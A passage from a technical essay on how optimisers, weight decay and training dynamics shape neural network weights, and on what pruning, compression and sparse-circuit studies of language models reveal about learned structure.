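where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that when λ|w| is much less than 1, this is nearly g = −ελw, the condition for a squared penalty of strength ελ. In their language models ε was 10⁻⁸, so a decay of 0.1 gives a strength of only 10⁻⁹. That seems far too weak to explain the lower ranks they measured, so the effect probably comes from how training proceeds and not from where it would eventually settle.

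Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW converges when it uses all the data at each step, it ends at a candidate solution to the problem of minimizing the original loss with every weight's magnitude capped at 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay. With a decay of 0.1, the cap is 10, so the product of two weights can be as large as 100 without penalty. This cap does not favor weights of zero. The result may not apply because, as *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) notes, nobody has shown that AdamW converges in general.

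Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, study an algorithm that writes each weight as a product of equal factors and adapts the step sizes. In the version they compare to AdamW, three factors give the penalty

```
0.75 |w|^(4/3) + 1.5 ε |w|^(2/3)
```

The first term is flat at zero, so it doesn't produce zeros. The second term can produce them, but ε makes it very small. The comparison with AdamW is loose, but it gives another reason to doubt that the simple derivation carries over.

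Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and makes its updates about equally large in every direction. According to *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), a single Muon update produces a full-rank matrix, whereas AdamW builds one over many low-rank updates. With AdamW, output projections that started at zero were still gaining rank at the end of training. The experiments didn't cover larger transformers.

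*Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests a penalty that lowers rank directly. With the Muon optimiser, loss rose steeply when rank fell substantially. Reaching an average rank of about 300 required a penalty strength of 0.8 with the Adam optimiser, 0.4 with Muon and 4 with Lion, another optimiser. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) found that Muon regularised the singular values of the separate query, key and value matrices in a Llama model with half a billion weights, while AdamW did not.

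Two networks trained on the same data can differ in rank because of the optimiser, so low rank on its own is weak evidence about the structure of the data or the kind of solution a network has learned.

### Spare weights, small starting values and noise

Networks also start with more weights than most tasks need. In Kobayashi and colleagues' linear network, weight decay keeps only as many directions as there are singular values above λ, however wide the hidden layer is.

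The spare neurons can become copies of useful ones instead of disappearing. Suppose a task needs a total strength of 4 from two neurons that respond to the same thing. An absolute-value penalty is 4 whether the strengths are 4 and 0 or 2 and 2, so it doesn't favour zeros over duplicates. The penalty for three factors is about 3.8 for strengths of 4 and 0, and about 4.8 for 2 and 2, so it favours a single neuron.

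Training usually begins with small random weights, so a weight that receives no gradient stays small, and weight decay shrinks it further. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, AdamW removes 0.01% of such a weight at each step, or about 63% over 10,000 steps. Setting the weight to zero then has little effect, but only because the network never used it.

Earlier work cited by Kobayashi and colleagues shows that small starting weights can lead to low rank in deep linear networks, even without weight decay. In a product ab, each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so small weights grow slowly at first. If both start at 0.01 and the data support the connection with strength s, they grow roughly as e^(st) over time t. At t = 3, they reach about 0.2 if s is 1, but only 0.018 if s is 0.2. The network therefore learns the strongest patterns first, and if training stops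 early, it has learned little of the weak ones.

Noise can strengthen this effect. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step contains some random error. In a product ab, the error in each weight's step is multiplied by the other weight. Noise can push a connection towards zero, but once both weights are near zero, the noise is too weak to easily push them away again.

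Zihan Wang and Arthur Jacot, cited by Kobayashi and colleagues, found that noise strengthened the low-rank effect of a squared penalty in deep linear networks. They describe one-way jumps from high to low rank, which is consistent with this argument. Adam enlarges steps where gradients are small, so the trap should be weaker with Adam.

### Simplification during training

If networks find compact solutions, they should become simpler as they begin to generalise. In the modular-addition network, memorised answers faded as the general method replaced them. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) measures how complexity changes during delayed generalisation, without counting zero weights or summing squared weights.

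For each pair of inputs, they moved along a straight line from one to the other and checked whether the network's output also followed a straight line. If it did, the network was probably applying the same linear rule to both. They combined the results for all pairs into an estimate of how many different linear rules the network used. If the inputs formed two equal groups, each with its own rule, and the output never followed a straight line from one group to the other, the estimate would be two.

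They applied this to modular addition, combining rearrangements of five objects, and XOR on several digits. After the networks had memorised the training examples, the number of rules fell linearly with the loss on new examples. The sum of squared weights was less regularly related to that loss. On the XOR task, the number of rules fell, rose and fell again, apparently because the network switched between two general solutions.

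This is good evidence that small networks simplify as they generalise, although it comes from tasks with short exact rules. The measure counts linear pieces, so it doesn't distinguish a program from a smooth surface with few folds.

Stronger weight decay can also help a network learn later tasks, even if its loss is higher at first. Han and colleagues trained a model for longer than usual and got a loss of 2.71 with a decay of 1.0, compared with 2.61 with the default of 0.1. After further training on reasoning tasks, the model trained with the stronger decay did better. They suggest that lower rank in attention may keep the model from fitting noise. But stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made topics and sentiment easier to read from the activations, so rank may not be the cause.

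Networks with very different weights can also make similar predictions throughout training. Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the design, size, optimiser, starting weights and weight decay. Fifty dimensions captured 98% of the distances between their predictions. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, three dimensions captured about 84%.

Networks of different designs followed distinguishable paths, but the optimiser and weight decay had little effect on the path. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of similar design and moved further along it with each update. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the path of the others when trained on the real labels.

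Every network starts with uninformed predictions and ends near the right answers. These shared endpoints alone don't explain why the paths are similar, because the networks didn't take the most direct route between them. Something about the task and this way of training seems to determine the order in which they learn the examples. Weight decay barely changed the path, so the mechanisms that shrink weights probably don't explain it.

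### Complexity without zeros

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures complexity by how much of the weight space gives nearly the same loss. A network can make the same predictions with different weights, which classical statistics assumes is impossible. For example, in the toy network that multiplies its input by a and then b, every pair with ab = 1 gives the same output.

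If the right answer is 0 instead, the squared error for an input of 1 is w₁²w₂², where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights. This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best solutions form a cross along the two axes rather than a smooth curve. From the point (0, 0), changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it.

The theory looks at how quickly the area of good solutions shrinks as the permitted loss t gets smaller. Apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor, the area is proportional to t^c, where c is the learning coefficient. For weights between −1 and 1:

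| Loss | Area with loss below t | c | Share of the square at t = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πt | 1 | 0.008% |
| w₁²w₂² | 4√t (1 + ½ ln(1/t)) | ½ | 5.6% |

An ordinary model with d parameters has a coefficient of d/2. The second loss has two weights but the same coefficient as an ordinary model with one. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, gives the example of a model with ten weights whose loss is a sum of only eight squares, so its coefficient is 4 instead of 5.

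A low coefficient doesn't require any weights to be zero. If the right answer in the toy network is 1, the loss is (ab − 1)², and the point (1, 1) lies on a curve of equally good solutions. The coefficient there is also ½, although both weights are 1.

In Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all settings of the weights, the coefficient c acts as a penalty for complexity. With n examples, Bayesian learning roughly favours the solution with the lowest n × loss + c ln n, where loss is measured above its minimum. Suppose a simple solution has c = 10 and a loss of 0.01, while a complex one has c = 50 and a loss of 0. At 1,000 examples the totals are about 79 and 345, which favours the simple solution. By 100,000 examples the order has reversed, with totals of about 1,115 and 576.

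Gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, and Murfet says there is no rigorous justification for applying the prediction to it. But his group found four or five distinct stages, mostly invisible in the loss curve, when training transformers with about three million weights.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues connect the coefficient to how coarsely a network's weights can be rounded in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). They argue that, ignoring smaller terms, keeping the added loss below t takes about (c/d) log₂(1/t) bits per weight. With t = 1/1024, an ordinary model, which has c/d = 0.5, needs 5 bits per weight, while a model with c/d = 0.1 needs 1.

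They tested the relationship on Pythia, a family of open language models with snapshots saved during training. For each snapshot, they found the fewest distinct values the weights could be rounded to while keeping the rise in loss below 0.5. They estimated the coefficient by randomly sampling nearby weights and measuring how much the loss rose. In models with up to 6.9 billion weights, the required precision rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient over much of training (R² = 0.98).

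The fits leave out some snapshots, and the estimates depend on the settings of the random search. Nobody knows the true coefficients of models this large. Still, two quite different measurements agree, which suggests that the coefficient reflects something real about compressibility.

Later Pythia snapshots had higher coefficients and needed finer rounding, so their weights became less compressible as the models learned. This differs from delayed generalisation, where a network trains repeatedly on one small task. A language model is continually trained on new patterns and may need more complex weights to store them. Conklin and colleagues found that a different language model's activations became more compressed late in training. The two findings can both hold, since a network may need more precise weights to discard more of its input.

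Furman's hypothesis lacks a way to measure the length of the "effective program" in the weights, and the learning coefficient could help with this. It accounts for duplicates and unused directions that counting zeros would miss. But a network that has fitted a smooth surface could have an equally low coefficient. The coefficient measures how precisely the weights have to be specified, which doesn't show whether they contain a surface or a program.

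## What pruning and compression show about a trained network

Even if training had put no structure into a network's weights, researchers could prune many of the smallest ones with little effect. In a normal distribution, the bell curve from which networks' starting weights often come, the values closest to zero contribute very little to the total squared size:

| Smallest weights removed | Share of squared size removed | Correlation between old and new output |
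|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 0.96 |
| 70% | 22% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 56% | 0.66 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.29 |

The last column is for a neuron that sums many unrelated inputs of similar size. The variance of its output is proportional to the sum of its squared weights, so removing half the weights removes only 7% of the variance. A network that still works after losing half its weights therefore needs no special explanation. When 90% of the weights are removed, each neuron loses more than half its variance and the errors build up from layer to layer. A network that still works after that probably has something that random weights lack.

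### Early pruning and lottery tickets

A weight's size is only a rough guide to its importance. In 1989, Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed a better measure, and Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, apply a version of it to current language models. By the end of training, the loss is nearly flat around each weight's value, so removing a weight w raises the loss by roughly

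```
½ H w²
```

where H measures how sharply the loss curves as that weight changes. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 gives 0.25, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 gives only 0.125. Pruning by size would remove the wrong one.

Lee, Jang and colleagues note in *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) that researchers commonly pruned earlier networks by 90% or more. The best-known pruning experiment is Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's 2018 work on the lottery ticket hypothesis. They trained a network, kept only its largest weights, reset those to their values from before training, and trained the pruned network again. It reached about the same accuracy as the full network. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

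A popular, stronger version of the hypothesis holds that a subnetwork is already fairly good at the task before training, and that training strengthens it and suppresses the rest. The forum post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* rejects this version as implausible for large networks. A commenter on the post says the original experiment showed only that the subnetwork could learn the task on its own, and that even this did not hold for larger networks. Frankle and others later found that larger networks had to be reset to values from early in training, when they had already learned something.

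The experiment is good evidence that a sparse solution exists and that training can reach it from the right starting point. The full network may still have found a different solution that used many more of its weights.

### How far language models can be pruned

Language models are harder to prune. Lee and colleagues describe a "sparsity wall" at 50% to 60%, beyond which the usual methods fail. These methods prune a finished model once, layer by layer, without retraining. The most common ones, SparseGPT and Wanda, use a small sample of text to decide which weights to remove.

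Recent methods do better by retraining the remaining weights. The results below use perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens. The accuracies are averages over seven multiple-choice tests, four with four options and three with two, so guessing would score about 36%. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same seven-test format but reports slightly different scores for the unpruned model.

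| Model | Sparsity | Retraining | Perplexity | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0% | – | 5.5 | 59.7% | Jang and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70% | None (SparseGPT) | 26.0 | 42.1% | Jang and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70% | 524 million tokens | 7.5 | 52.1% | Jang and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 90% | 67 million tokens | 27.0 | 38.5% | Lee and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 90% | 67 million tokens | 21.0 | 38.8% | Randrianantenaina and colleagues |
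| LLaMA-2-7B | 90% | 524 million tokens | 11.6 | 42.3% | Jang and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 99% | 524 million tokens | 19.7 | 37.8% | Jang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | – | 6.9 | 65.1% | Jang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 524 million tokens | 9.0 | 57.8% | Jang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 524 million tokens | 13.5 | 44.8% | Jang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 524 million tokens | 23.4 | 39.0% | Jang and colleagues |

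Lee and colleagues describe their 90%-sparse models as keeping "high model fidelity", and Jang and colleagues describe strong performance at up to 99% sparsity. These descriptions are fair compared with earlier pruning methods, which produce perplexities in the thousands at these sparsities, but not compared with the original models. At 99% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B is about two percentage points better than guessing, whereas the unpruned model is 24 points better.

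Tests that require the model to write its own answer show larger losses. Jang and colleagues gave pruned versions of Qwen3-8B the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and the factual questions in NQ-Open:

| Sparsity | GSM8K | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.6% | 25.9% |
| 70% | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

One problem is to calculate the pay of someone who works 45 hours at $10 an hour, with 1.2 times that rate after the first 40. The 70%-sparse model correctly calculated $400 for the first 40 hours and an overtime rate of $12. It then added $12 for only one overtime hour instead of five, and answered $412. The 95%-sparse model only repeated parts of the question.

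The share of weights a model can do without depends heavily on the amount of retraining. At 99% sparsity, Jang and colleagues' method gave LLaMA-2-7B a perplexity of 41 after 67 million tokens, and about 20 after eight times as many tokens from more varied text.

The speed of pruning also matters. When Jang and colleagues removed 90% of the weights in one step and then retrained, perplexity was 14.1, compared with 11.6 when they removed them in 50 steps with retraining in between. Their schedule removes most of the weights early, so the model is already 79% sparse halfway through the steps. After each step, retraining adjusts the remaining weights to partly compensate for the ones removed. By the end, the surviving weights may do things they didn't do in the original model, which makes them a poor guide to how it worked.

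Methods that remove whole units rather than single weights also often fail at these levels. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) tested several on the Qwen3 family at sparsities from 50% to 99%. At high sparsity, most either gave a model with infinite perplexity or produced no model at all. Even the paper's own method couldn't prune the smaller models to 99%.

### Whether the removed weights were spare

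If most of a large model's weights were useless, removing them should leave a model much better than a small unpruned one with the same number of weights. Jang and colleagues made this comparison twice, and the pruned model was only slightly better each time. OPT-1.3B with 90.5% of its weights removed had a perplexity of 25.2, compared with 27.6 for the unpruned OPT-125M. Qwen2.5-1.5B at 67% sparsity had a perplexity of 12.0, compared with 12.9 for the unpruned Qwen2.5-0.5B.

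With less retraining, a pruned large model can do worse than an unpruned model with the same number of weights. Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned 90% of the weights from LLaMA-2-70B, leaving about 7 billion, and got a perplexity of 11.7, worse than the 5.5 of the unpruned 7-billion-weight model. In these cases, pruning removed most of the large model's advantage over the small one, so many of the removed weights must have been useful.

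### Larger and longer-trained models

Larger models have more weights to spare, so we might expect them to prune more easily. Jang and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they used the same number of retraining tokens for every size. The table gives the factor by which pruning raised perplexity:

| Model | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
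| Qwen3-8B | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

Model size makes almost no difference to how much performance is lost at up to 90% sparsity, but at 99% the larger models lose more. The difference at 99% may come from the training settings, since the 13-billion-weight LLaMA was trained at that level with a fifth of the learning rate used for the 7-billion-weight one. The two Qwen models also come from different generations, so size is not the only difference between them.

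Results differ with other pruning methods. Randrianantenaina and colleagues found a slightly smaller proportional loss for LLaMA-2-13B than for the 7-billion-weight version at 90%. *COMPACT* (2025) removes rare tokens from the vocabulary and units from the layers between attention steps, and reports that removing units works better in larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. After pruning removed many of these heads, other parts of the network compensated for some of the damage, but less so in larger models. When heads were pruned at random, there was no clear trend with model size.

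These studies provide less evidence about longer training because they don't prune the same model at different stages of training. Urdshals and colleagues found that later Pythia snapshots needed finer rounding, which suggests that longer training makes language models harder to prune, but rounding and pruning are different tests.

### Redundancy without zeros

Networks can be highly redundant even when pruning damages them. Chicchi, Giambagli and colleagues (2021), in *On the training of sparse and dense deep neural networks*, gave each connection a fixed random number and trained only a few values for each neuron. A connection's weight was its random number multiplied by the difference between a value for the sending neuron and a value for the receiving neuron. On MNIST digits, with a hidden layer of 500 neurons, this method trained 1,794 values instead of 397,000 weights and reached about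 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. Almost none of the weights need to be zero, but the trained values and a random seed are enough to reproduce them all.

Low-rank updates work in a similar way for language models. LoRA, a common method for adapting a trained model, keeps the original weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an update of rank 32 has 262,144 adjustable numbers, about 1.6% of the full matrix's. LoRA works well for many tasks, which shows that the change is simple but doesn't show that the original matrix is. But when Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B to 90% sparsity with Wanda, retraining with LoRA brought perplexity down to 44, while retraining all the remaining weights brought it down to 31.

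Whole layers can be redundant too. In 2024, Andrey Gromov and colleagues found that they could remove up to about half the layers of some language models, with a little retraining, before scores on question-answering tests dropped sharply. If a layer adds little to the residual stream, the next layer receives nearly the same input without it, even if the removed layer's weights were neither small nor sparse.

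*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik et al., 2025) proposes that the weights of networks trained for different tasks differ mainly along a few common directions. If so, a short list of coordinates along those directions could describe each network. The evidence came from more than 1,100 models, but about 500 of these were LoRA updates to the same Mistral model, and updates to the same starting weights could easily have directions in common. Networks that start from different random weights are harder to compare, because they can contain the same neurons in a different order.

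### How many bits a weight stores

Researchers can also measure redundancy by how many bits each weight needs. Language models commonly store each weight in 16 bits but don't need all 16. Jang and colleagues found that rounding the remaining weights of pruned Qwen3-8B models to 8 bits had almost no effect. Rounding to 4 bits raised perplexity by 0.41 at 70% sparsity and by 0.18 at 90%.

In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and estimated that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight after seeing each fact many times. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalise from, and estimated that the models could memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. The two figures measure different things, but both are well below 16 bits per weight.

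These estimates limit how much stored information can survive pruning. Suppose a model stores 2 bits per weight and loses 99% of its weights. The remaining 1% can hold at most 16 bits each, or 0.16 bits per original weight. Their positions can add at most about 0.08 bits per original weight. The pruned model can therefore hold at most about 0.24 bits per original weight, which is 12% of what the original stored. A model that isn't close to its capacity could lose much less.

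Storing the positions of a pruned network's remaining weights takes up a lot of space in practice. At 95% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B has a twentieth of its original weights, but Jang and colleagues report that it uses about a sixth of the original memory, partly because of these stored positions.

### Poggio's prediction

Poggio's theory of compositional sparsity leads him to a much more optimistic prediction about pruning the MLP layers of a transformer, which process each position separately between the attention steps. He argues that each neuron in these layers must compute a function of a small number of inputs, k, and that k doesn't depend on the width of the network. It should therefore be possible to prune the layers until each neuron has a number of inputs roughly proportional to k, with minimal retraining and the same accuracy. He adds that language models can lose up to 99% of their weights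 in some cases without significant harm, but gives no reference for this figure.

Each MLP neuron in LLaMA-2-7B takes 4,096 inputs, so 99% sparsity would leave it with about 41 on average. At that level, the model is barely better than guessing on multiple-choice tests. Qwen3-8B fails nearly all GSM8K problems even at 90% sparsity. The retraining in these experiments was short compared with the original training, so the models got roughly the treatment Poggio describes, and they lost most of their abilities.

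The experiments aren't an exact test of the prediction. They pruned attention as well as the MLP layers, and pruning attention may have caused some of the damage. Poggio also says that pruning has to match the function's underlying structure, and a better method might match it more closely. But this condition makes the prediction hard to refute, because any failure could mean the researchers removed the wrong weights.

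His theory also predicts that if k stays the same as networks get wider, the share of weights they need will fall. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations and the smaller model has 4,096, so the larger model's share should be 80% as large. The results for the two models don't show this drop, but the difference in width is small and the learning rates weren't the same.

### Whether the prediction follows from the theory

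Even if the theorem behind Poggio's prediction is correct, it doesn't imply that trained weights are sparse. Take a neuron with four inputs and no zero weights:

```
w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + (w₃x₃ + w₄x₄)
```

The right-hand side combines three two-input parts, so the function is compositionally sparse. A neuron with 4,096 inputs can be split in the same way into 12 levels of two-input parts. Every dense network therefore has a sparse form, including one with random weights. But removing the smallest 99% of a random network's weights would remove about 92% of the sum of their squares. If the theorem holds for networks that can't be pruned, it can't guarantee that trained networks can be.

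The sparse form is a different network, usually with more layers. Reaching it from a dense network would require rebuilding the computation, whereas pruning only deletes parts of it. Poggio writes that training often needs dense networks with many spare weights to find a sparse solution. Something else would have to lead training to the sparse form. Weight decay is one candidate, but its effect in language models seems weak at ordinary settings.

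Whether a neuron's weights are sparse also depends on the choice of axes. Poggio's prediction allows the coordinates to be reordered, which moves zeros around but can't create any. An MLP neuron takes its input from the residual stream, where a single feature can be a direction spread across all the axes. A neuron that responds to only that feature could still have 4,096 non-zero weights. The prediction seems more plausible if it is about features rather than weights, but setting individual weights to zero wouldn't test that version.

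### Untrained networks and shuffled masks

Successful pruning can also be misleading, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a way of learning. A commenter on *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes an experiment in which researchers left the networks' random weights unchanged and trained only a mask, which specifies whether each weight stays or becomes zero. The masked networks reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%.

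According to the post, it would be wrong to say that the random network already contained the solution. If every pair of neurons had several connections, with strengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, keeping only those with strengths 1 and 4 would give a total of 5, and other choices would give any other whole number. A mask could turn this network into almost any circuit of the same size, but it would be strange to say that the network contained all of them beforehand, because the information is in the mask. Before pruning, the subnetwork's neurons also receive signals from the rest of the network, so possibly none of them respond to dogs, even if the pruned version recognises dogs perfectly.

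A circuit that performs well after pruning may not be one that the original network used. A useful control is to run the same circuit search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, it probably created the circuit.

Another control is to randomly shuffle the positions of the removed weights within each layer, keeping the number removed the same. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues did this with three methods that choose which weights to remove before training starts, and the networks trained just as well or better. Those methods evidently chose a suitable number of weights for each layer, but their choice of particular weights didn't help. Shuffling did reduce accuracy for networks pruned after training, so the positions of their remaining weights do carry information.

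One comparison by Jang and colleagues suggests that retraining can hide the difference between good and bad masks, although they don't report a shuffled control for language models. At 70% sparsity and without retraining, pruning LLaMA-2-7B by weight size gave a perplexity of about 44,000, Wanda gave 70 and SparseGPT gave 26. After retraining, all three were between 7.7 and 8.1. At 99% sparsity, the choice of method still mattered, with perplexities from 36 to 50 for these three and about 20 for gradual pruning.

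### What each account predicts about pruning

Each account of learning can explain why a network has spare weights, but they suggest different patterns:

| Account | Structure expected in the weights | Likely effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | Few important directions, not necessarily any zeros | Gradual errors, worst for inputs far from the training data |
| Programs | Few inputs to each piece | Little change until a needed piece fails, then errors wherever the network uses that piece |
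| Symbols | Shared machinery for all items in a role | Similar damage for familiar and unfamiliar items |
| Curved representations | Low rank, with many non-zero weights | Confusion between neighbouring values, such as June and July |

These are tendencies, not strict predictions. A program that runs on a curve could also confuse neighbouring values, and a network could store several copies of a program and fail gradually. How far a network can be pruned is even less informative. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compares networks that learned modular addition suddenly, after a delay, with others that learned it steadily. Both groups learned the same features but differed greatly in how far they could be pruned. Among the steady learners, those that could be pruned further had a higher final training loss. The level of sparsity therefore can't show which features a network has.

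The kinds of error a pruned network makes might be more useful, but they are easy to overinterpret. When Jang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B, its performance fell more on mathematics than on factual recall. A moderate loss of accuracy at each step of a problem could account for the whole drop in mathematics. If a problem takes eight steps and every step has to be right, a success rate of 98.4% per step gives 88% overall, and 85.3% gives 28%. Those are about the scores of the original model and the 70%-sparse one. This explanation is simpler than supposing that reasoning depends on a delicate program while facts are stored more robustly.

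A better test would be to prune a network using ordinary inputs, test it on unusual ones without retraining, and compare the results with those from a shuffled mask. If accuracy fell steadily with distance from the inputs used for pruning, that would be evidence that the network had learned a fitted surface rather than a general rule. The large pruning studies retrain their models and test them on standard benchmarks, because their aim is to make models cheaper to run.

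Even that test would depend on pruning along the right directions. In the network that adds modulo 113, the ten directions that matter are combinations of many neurons, so deleting weights one at a time would not have revealed them.

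## Reading what was learned from the weights themselves

Deleting weights one at a time is informative only if a network's computation follows its axes. Researchers at OpenAI trained networks in which almost all weights are zero, which forces the computation to follow the axes. Goodfire and Anthropic have instead looked for directions that the computation follows in ordinary dense networks.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

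Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code with AdamW. After every step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, though a weight could return if a later step made it large enough. The matrices started dense, and the share of weights kept fell over roughly the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one activation in four to be non-zero. They kept one part dense, a table of which tokens tend to follow which, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store common pairs.

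A neuron with only a handful of incoming weights can't detect a concept that is spread across hundreds of axes. Training under this constraint therefore favors networks that represent each concept on a few axes, where researchers can find it.

The researchers then tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. One was whether to end a string with a single or a double quote. Another was whether to follow a variable name with ".add" or "+=", which depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. To find it, they trained an on-off switch for every unit and held each switched-off unit at its average value.

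These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections in sparse models as in dense models that predicted Python code equally well. Widening a model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

### Closing a string

The quote-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An edge is a non-zero weight, and a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. In this code, an opening bracket and the quote after it form a single token, either `("` or `('`.

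Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to quote tokens. One is positive for both kinds of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it encodes the quote type. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to positions where the first neuron is active and copies the quote type from there.

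For example, suppose the query and key give a score of 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the quote gets 148/(148 + 9), or about 94% of the attention. If the quote type is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

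This is close to a rule a programmer might write. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of these units respond to the same thing throughout the training data, but others also respond to unrelated things outside the task.

### Predicting mistakes with brackets

The circuit that decides between one closing bracket and two averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, then compares it with a threshold. That suggests two ways to fool it. With made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15, they look like this:

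| Input | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the circuit closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One, which is wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two, which is wrong |

Gao and colleagues found that a comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list twice, and that long nested lists made the full, unpruned model close too few brackets. A circuit that existed only after pruning would be unlikely to predict the full model's mistakes this well.

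Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is some of the best evidence that a sparse model can show how a dense one works, but it is indirect because Gao and colleagues didn't trace the computation in the dense models. Those models could miss distant brackets for some other reason.

The simple description of the circuit also omits that the next attention layer largely repeats the counting step. The researchers removed this copy by hand and strengthened the original to compensate. So the network still has redundancy even when nearly all its weights are zero.

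### Looking up a variable

The task with sets and strings is the closest to computing with symbols. In one version, the variable is always called "current". An attention head copies the name to the place where the code assigns the variable a value. When the name appears again, another head matches it against the copy and retrieves the variable's type.

Programs also look up a variable's value by its name. But because the name never changes in this version, a circuit that works only for the word "current" would also pass. The researchers call this circuit only partly interpretable and are less sure of it than of the quote circuit. The swap tests on small networks, which give a word a role it never had in training, are stronger evidence for variables.

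### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste that speed. Gao and colleagues think that better software would help but that sparse networks will probably never be as efficient as dense ones.

They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. At a fixed total size, sparser models have smaller circuits but make worse predictions. Training for longer improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger. Some of the circuits' simplicity may therefore come from the models' limited abilities, and a more capable sparse model might need messier circuits for the same tasks.

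### Circuits that pruning creates

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication that raised a more basic problem. He trained sparse and dense transformers on simple English stories and used three tasks: choosing a pronoun to match a name, choosing one to match the earlier of two names, and deciding between a full stop and a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense ones on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

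Drori then ran the same search on a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name. The model would not have learned this pattern from stories. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, but it had about 30 nodes, while the circuit for the real pronoun task had about 10. The search had probably created this circuit, as similar searches can do in networks with random weights.

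He also compared units before and after pruning. One node in a pronoun circuit was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, an attention head that concentrated on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over the text after pruning. The pruned circuit still worked because the search had kept only value channels that respond to names.

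The most damaging test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", to match Leo. Drori pruned the model using only pairs of names with opposite genders. On those pairs, a circuit gets the right answer whether it matches the gender of the first name or picks the opposite of the second. If both names are female, picking the opposite gives "him" instead of "her". The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender pairs and 81% of same-gender pairs, so it couldn't have relied on picking the opposite. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of their circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender pairs.

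Drori faults the pruning method, which optimizes only for low loss and few nodes, and says his results aren't evidence against sparse training itself. His version of the method may also have been worse than OpenAI's. He set removed units to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. He later suspected that setting them to their averages would have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task.

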